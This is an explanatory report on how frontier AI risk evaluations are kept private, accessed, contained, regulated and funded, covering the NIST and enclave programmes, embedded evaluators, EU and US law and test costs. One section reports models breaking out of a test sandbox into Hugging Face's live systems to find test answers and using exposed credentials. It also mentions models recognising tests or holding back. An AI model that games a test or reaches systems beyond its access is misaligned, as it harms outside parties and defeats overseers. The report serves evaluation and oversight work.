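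Keeping the questions private protects them better, but an evaluator who tests a company's model through its ordinary interface sends every question to that company's servers. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the developer has its model to protect and the evaluator has its hidden questions.

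New test questions avoid contamination for a while, because a model can't have trained on questions written after its training data was collected. But someone has to keep writing them, which is expensive in a field like virology, and a score from March isn't directly comparable with one from September because the questions are different. Evaluators can keep some of the March questions private and reuse them in September to see whether the new set is harder.

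### Blind testing by a third party

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on hidden data. It acts as a neutral host between data providers and model providers (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST publishes each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

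The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, including some that use sensitive but unclassified government data. For now, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. None of the first three tests covers a dangerous capability, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. But the programme shows that one host can protect both the questions and the models if the owners of each trust it.

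A pilot that Google described in August 2026 needed less trust. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that the model answered the questions inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI verification organisation AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

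OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology data. The 2026 pilot was a better test because both sides had real secrets. But it used one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on Google's own cloud, so nobody yet knows how well the method handles a long agent test on a leading model. The method also makes errors harder to correct, because a developer can't object to a faulty question it never sees.

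### How private testing can favour large firms

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Users keep writing new prompts, so memorising a fixed set of questions helps little. But in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

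Picking the best of 27 scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, an advantage that a small company submitting one model doesn't get. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points above the true level.

Large companies also received more of the users' prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%, or about 0.36% each. To test how much this data helps, they trained a small model on different mixtures. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture.

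The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said they had openly offered private testing to all developers. Even so, hiding the questions doesn't make a test fair if some companies get more attempts than others and nobody publishes the failures. In a risk evaluation, a developer could test 27 versions for willingness to help criminals and report only the safest score. A host can prevent this by publishing every submission or by limiting each developer to a few.

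### Three levels of access to closed models

Most leading models are closed, so outsiders can test only what the company lets them reach. Stanford HAI describes a review of seven companies' policies that found companies can restrict researchers' accounts and block the requests researchers need to make. Formal evaluators get more access, but the amount varies. The EU Code requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative".

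| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, which may include versions without refusals and the model's written reasoning; basic facts about tools, safeguards and the company's own tests | Whether the model shows a skill under the evaluator's prompts; whether a failure was a refusal |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and some internal activity; the company's test methods, sample sizes and margins of error | How far training raises the skill; how likely rare answers are; whether the company's methods support its figures |
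| AL3 | Also full internal activity and custom training methods; the company's full test reports and transcripts | Whether the model has skills or faults that prompts miss; whether a low score reflects poor testing |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when a release depends on the result.

Token probabilities are an example of what the second level adds. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with "Yes". An evaluator who can only read replies has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing this in 1,000 attempts. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can read the 1 in 1,000 figure after one attempt.

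At the third level, evaluators can look for signs inside the model that it is holding back or has recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness makes this kind of access necessary, though Apollo does such evaluations and so stands to benefit.

Giving evaluators more access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. An evaluator could work out details of the model's design from its output probabilities, or carry what it learned at one company to a rival. Full transcripts may contain dangerous biological information or ways around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example with interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, rooms for reading documents on site, and accounts that expire.

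Evaluators also need time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or repair many that break.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company knows and what outside evaluators know. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture.

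Publication rights depend on the evaluator's tier:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological risks, is in this tier.
- In the second tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge them in public.
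- METR is in the third tier, which combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners get their powers from the law, while Anthropic chose METR and decided what it could see.

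OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a separate job for each. Transluce, for example, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

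Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

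Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

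Critics of these programmes also doubt that access is enough, as in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of the problem. METR freely published its main conclusions about how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot check.

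METR's right to disclose the redactions still helps readers know how much they are taking on trust. Repeatable tests would leave them less to take on trust. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. An embedded team could, for instance, publish its code and a harmless version of each task so that others could at least check the method.

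### When a test harms people outside it

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they escaped it and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) says all the evidence suggests that the models were pursuing this narrow goal. The models also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services, and OpenAI's review found a few more accounts that its models had accessed during other evaluations.

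Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI then tightened its controls and accepted that this would slow its research. The incident also exposes a weakness in private tests, because the model under test went looking for the answers, whereas evaluators usually worry that the developer will see them. Evaluators therefore need to store solutions where a skilled attacker couldn't reach them.

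Anthropic then searched its own records and found a different kind of incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner.

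### What containment costs in realism

A real attacker has internet access, so a test without it may underestimate the model. Suppose a model solves 33% of the hospital tasks offline but would solve 45% with internet access. If the alarm threshold is 40%, the developer would release the model after the safer offline test, even though the more realistic test would have put it over the threshold. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports calls for more realistic test environments after the Hugging Face incident, although the most obvious response to the incident was to cut tests off from the internet.

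Evaluators can recover some realism by giving the agent a saved copy of the web pages it is likely to need. They can also build imitation services that respond when the agent logs in, sends a message or attacks them. But missing pages may help the agent recognise that it is being tested, and an imitation contains only the problems its designers thought of. A hospital that wants to know how its coding agent would react to an unfamiliar website will learn little from a copy with no unfamiliar websites in it.

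How strictly to isolate a test depends on what the evaluator is testing. A test of hacking skill with the safeguards off needs the strictest isolation, even if that makes the score too low and the developer has to add a safety margin. A shop's chatbot that can only read a test account can do much less damage, so its evaluators can reasonably allow more contact with live systems.

### Combining openness and secrecy

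Evaluators can share the parts of a test that let others check the method, while protecting the parts that would spoil the test or help an attacker.

| Design | What everyone can see | What stays hidden | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code with private items | The software, grader and a few sample tasks | The tasks that count | Whether the hidden tasks are as sound as the samples |
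| Trusted host | The procedure, scores and margins of error | The tasks and the model | Whether the host made a mistake |
| Enclave | The procedure and the scores | The tasks from the developer, and the weights from the evaluator | Whether a faulty task affected the score |
| Delayed release | Every task, once new ones have replaced it | The current tasks | The latest score, until the release |

The hospital team could combine several of these methods. It could publish its agent, its grader and five sample tasks, and give the other 35 to a government institute. Before the test, the institute would publish a hash of the task file. Anyone who later received the file could confirm that nobody had changed it after seeing the results. The institute would run the model on an isolated network and publish the score for every version the developer submitted.

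A second institute that had no part in writing the tasks could solve a sample of them by hand and look for broken graders and wrong answers. After a year, the first institute could release the old tasks and replace them. It should hold back any log that reveals a flaw in software that hospitals use, at least until the maker has fixed the flaw and the hospitals have installed the update.

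## What should small developers have to test, and who should pay?

Hidden tasks, isolated networks and outside evaluators cost money that a small developer may not have. How much a law should require of a small developer depends on what it does. A start-up might train its own model from scratch. Other developers, like the three programmers with the hospital repair tool, fine-tune a model whose weights anyone can download. Others build a product, such as a shop's chatbot, on a model that another firm trained.

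### What the law requires

The table summarises the duties in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the text of California's statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and a law firm's guide to New York's statute, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| The small developer | European Union | California and New York |
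|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model | Above 10²³ operations: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵: risk evaluations too | Above 10²⁶ operations: a basic report on each model, and reports of serious incidents. A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Fine-tunes another firm's model | No duties as a model provider, unless the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing work that went into the original | None, unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations |
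| Builds a product on another firm's model | The AI Act's rules for AI systems, which depend on the use | None |

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (both rough assumptions), 10²³ operations cost about $140,000, 10²⁵ about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. A well-funded start-up can therefore cross the European threshold for risk evaluations. It may then argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also apply those duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

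If a company fine-tunes a model without knowing how much computing went into the original, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, reports that few modifications should reach the limit for now, though the Commission expects more to reach it later. A company that reaches the limit has to document only its own changes.

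California and New York now have identical size thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced New York's original definition of large developers, which was based on computing work, with California's revenue test. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

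### When is a test proportionate?

EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI testing. They propose that regulators check whether an evaluation is suitable, necessary and balanced.

A suitable evaluation provides at least minimal information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in the model's performance, relate to a specific risk scenario and follow sound measurement practice. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is at least as informative. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusion into the company's systems. An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information it provides.

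Suppose a start-up has trained a model that might help criminals find flaws in hospital software, and a regulator is considering three evaluations. All three are suitable. (The figures are invented.)

| Evaluation | Cost | Dangerous models it flags | Harmless models it flags | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked flaws: short programs with the faulty lines pointed out | $500 | 95% | 50% | Yes, it is the cheapest |
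| Planted flaws: 40 tasks in a custom-built sandbox | $30,000 | 85% | 20% | **No** |
| Past flaws: 100 flaws that attackers once exploited, run with public software | $20,000 | 95% | 10% | Yes, it is the most accurate |

The past-flaws test catches more of the dangerous models than the planted-flaws test, raises fewer false alarms and costs $10,000 less, so the regulator has no reason to require the planted-flaws test.

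The regulator must still decide whether the other two tests are worth their cost. Suppose 2% of models like this one are dangerous. If the marked-flaws test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises only to about 4%, because the test also flags half of all harmless models. The start-up can then drop the model or pay $20,000 for the past-flaws test, which will clear about 87% of the models that reach this stage (if the two tests' errors are independent). If dropping the model would cost the company $100,000, the test saves it $87,000 on average, before subtracting the price of the test. The test is worth buying whenever dropping the model would cost more than about $23,000.

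If the marked-flaws test doesn't flag the model, the chance of danger falls to about 0.2%. The past-flaws test would then be worth its $20,000 cost only if catching a dangerous model prevented more than about $10 million of damage. A regulator might reasonably stop testing there if the model could help attack one hospital, but continue if it could help start a pandemic.

Mougan and colleagues also recommend starting with cheap tests and adding harder ones if the results are unclear or worrying. They would weigh the burden against the provider's size, so a $20,000 cost would count as a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. But they note that EU law includes a precautionary principle, which favours testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

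Their example compares three real cyber evaluations. HonestCyberEval shows the model the pieces of code that contain an artificial flaw. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help probably can't do the real task, but a success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and covers more stages of an attack, but the evaluator has to set up several connected systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three pass the necessity test because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides at lower cost.

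Mougan and colleagues give no prices or error rates for these evaluations, and they leave the final balance to the regulator's judgement. For now, the method mostly helps a regulator organise its reasons. Several of the authors work at the AI Office, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says the paper doesn't commit the Office to anything.

### Relief for small firms in the EU Code

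A recital in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, promises simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms and those slightly larger. The specific relief is modest. Small signatories may include less detail in the report they send the AI Office on each model. They may also ask the Office for help with outside evaluations before release and with giving outside researchers access afterwards. The Office "may provide support or resources", so small firms can't count on getting that help.

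The requirements for rigour, elicitation, qualified staff and computing budgets apply to signatories of every size. Any signatory may go without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer needs no outside evaluators for the risk in question and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

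This path suits a small firm that is updating its own model. It is much harder to use with a rival's closed model as the reference, because the firm needs that model's weights and enough other information to assess its risks fully. A reference model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without having had a full risk assessment, if nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

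### Can lightweight benchmarks show that a model is similarly safe?

The inference is fairly strong when the new model is clearly weaker, because scores on capability benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. A model that does much worse than the reference model on all of them is probably worse at dangerous tasks too.

Comparing a model with a reference model gives weaker evidence when their scores are close. With 200 shared questions, the difference between the two scores can easily have a margin of error of six points or more. To narrow that to two points, the developer needs about 2,000 questions, which most tests of dangerous capability don't have. Requiring the model to score no higher than the reference on any benchmark is also a problem. On five independent benchmarks, a model exactly as capable as the reference has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of meeting that requirement, if ties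 are rare. The developer therefore has to allow a margin, and one wide enough to pass equally capable models will also let through some more capable ones.

Close scores can also hide a real difference. Two models that both solve nearly all of Cybench may differ greatly on a 32-step network attack. They may also perform equally well with a small token budget but differ once an attacker pays for 100 million tokens. A model fine-tuned on virology papers could even lose points on general benchmarks while becoming more useful to someone growing a virus.

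For tendencies such as deception, the case is weaker still, because Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. The argument must then rest mostly on the Code's other conditions, which depend on what the developer knows and is willing to report. A sensible regulator would accept the lighter path for a smaller model with ordinary training data and ask for at least one demanding agent test if the scores are close or the training data is specialised.

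### What the tests cost

The agent figures below come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which collected the fees that model companies charged for runs on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The other figures are estimates that assume a price of $10 per million tokens and pay of $25 an hour.

| Test | Typical cost | Highest recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's 3,668 multiple-choice questions, at 1,000 tokens each | $37 | |
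| Agent run: τ-bench, 50 airline tasks | $22 | $180 |
| Agent run: GAIA, 165 research tasks | $140 | $2,829 |
| Agent run: SWE-bench Verified, 50 programming tasks | $163 | $1,600 |
| One-day trial with 280 people | $56,000 in pay | |
| A laboratory trial as long as Hong's, about 24,000 hours | $600,000 in pay | |

Running a single programming task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the software around it. One run of all seven benchmarks that Ndzomga priced costs about $790 at the median. Five runs of all seven with the most expensive agents would cost about $38,000.

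For many small developers, staff time will cost more than computing. The Code's 20 business days come to about $8,000 in salary for an evaluator who earns $100,000 a year. With free tools such as Inspect, the team doesn't have to write the software, but somebody still has to read the logs.

### Asking fewer questions

Evaluators can cut the cost of a question set by choosing the most informative questions. They use item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, as Keller and colleagues did. In the simplest version, a question's information about ability is

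I = p(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model gets right half the time provides 0.25 units of information, while one that it gets right 95% of the time provides only 0.0475. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information). To reach a standard error of 0.316, an evaluator needs 10 units, which takes 40 questions of the first sort or 211 of the second.

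Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built ATLAS on this principle. They used the answers of more than 3,000 models to estimate how hard each question is, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and how often weak models get it right for unintended reasons, such as a lucky guess. ATLAS starts with a question of medium difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It picks each next question at random from the five most informative ones left, and stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough.

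On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ATLAS needed 41 of 5,600 questions. Its estimates differed from those based on all the questions by an average of 0.157 on an ability scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. An error of that size changes the predicted success rate by about 4 percentage points on a typical question that a model gets right half the time. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar saving on medical questions, where an average of 58 out of 2,815 was enough for a standard error of 0.316. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), tests that stopped once the ranking was clear cost 39% less than adaptive tests of fixed length.

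Risk evaluators can't always get these savings, which depend on already knowing each question's difficulty from many models' answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that this information may not exist for new or safety-critical tests. If only ten models have taken a private virology test, for example, their answers give a poor estimate of each question's difficulty.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compared several ways of predicting a full score from a few questions. The paper's own method was the most accurate when it had results from 30 or 50 earlier models to learn from, but it performed poorly with very few.

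New models can also break the pattern the selection depends on, for example if items that were hard for earlier models are easy for them. Li and colleagues report that their difficulty estimates transferred reasonably well to newer models, but they had data from thousands of models, which few risk evaluators will have.

For agents, Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. Even in the hardest comparison, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the accuracy of these predictions fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents ran on unfamiliar software.

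A buyer choosing the better of two agents needs only their ranking, but a developer with an alarm threshold of 40% needs the score. The filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, which is where a new dangerous skill would first appear. A small developer could reasonably run a shortened test every week during training and the full test before release.

### Who could pay

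| Source of money | What a small developer would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing services | Tests at little or no cost, run by people who do this regularly | Few places, and few tests of dangerous capabilities |
| The AI Office's tender | Possibly tools that the Office's contractors develop | The money is for enforcement |
| A pooled industry fund | Tests by an assessor that the developer didn't choose | Large companies must agree to pay for it |
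| The base model's provider | Results and test set-ups for the original model | They don't cover what the small developer changed |

NIST's programme of tests on hidden data is one example of a public service. In Europe, the AI Office opened a €9 million call for tenders in July 2025. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) lists its six lots. Five cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider social risks, and the sixth covers tests of agents. If the lots were equal, each would receive €1.5 million, enough for good software and perhaps one large trial with people. The contractors work for the AI Office, so small firms will benefit only if the Office lets them use the tools.

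Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their AI-related capital spending, or about $10 million to $50 million each, into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the American energy company whose auditor overlooked its fraud while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Their plan is for the largest companies' models, but a $10 million contribution would also pay for 500 tests of smaller developers' models at $20,000 each. However, the fund is voluntary, and large companies may not want to pay for their smaller rivals' tests.

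New York's law requires large developers to share the operating costs of the office that oversees them (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Lawmakers could extend such a levy to pay for small firms' tests. A proposed second act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Any such requirement makes it more important who hires the auditor.

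The cheapest option is for model providers to share their test results with the companies that build on their models, because one test of a base model can serve thousands of them. The AI Act already requires providers to give these companies information about a model's intended tasks, technical design and training data. The Commission's list of this information doesn't include the results of risk evaluations. Providers of free open-source models are also exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. If the provider of the hospital team's original model published its Cybench logs and settings, the team would need to test only its own version, which would halve its bill of about $740.

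Each developer could pay to test what it built or changed. The base model's provider would measure what the model can do, the fine-tuner would measure what its training altered, and the product builder would test its product with the tools and users listed in its scope statement. Public or pooled money would be best spent on trials with people, because they benefit everyone and no small firm can afford them.

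### Does exempting small firms leave a gap in safety?

In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature called for watching the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

Supporters of exemptions can argue that a model well behind the leading ones adds little to what criminals can already get. A fixed cost of $20,000 also hurts a three-person company far more than one with 3,000 people, so uniform rules could leave the market to the companies with the most dangerous models. Most small firms also build on a model that somebody else has already had to assess.

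Critics reply that a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer earns. A start-up with almost no revenue could raise $1 billion and spend $140 million training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California and New York law would require it to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. The EU's rules would cover the start-up because they depend on the amount of computation used in training, not on revenue.

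Fine-tuning is a gap in all three laws. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which can be enough to remove its safeguards. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the EU's limit of one third of the original compute is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 500,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. That limit is suitable for deciding who must write documentation, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has become more dangerous.

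Although criminals can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves and won't report it, a company that hosts or sells an altered model makes it available to people who couldn't have altered it. The company may also not realize that its changes made the model more dangerous, as when training on harmless repair work makes a model better at attacks.

Lawmakers could close much of this gap without holding small firms to the same requirements as Google. They could require companies to test a model before and after fine-tuning if they train it on hacking or pathogen data or weaken its refusals, and exempt everyone else. For the hospital team, the tests would cost a few hundred dollars in computing and take several days of reading logs. The start-up with the billion dollars can afford a full evaluation, and lawmakers could require one by setting a threshold that counts money raised as well as revenue.
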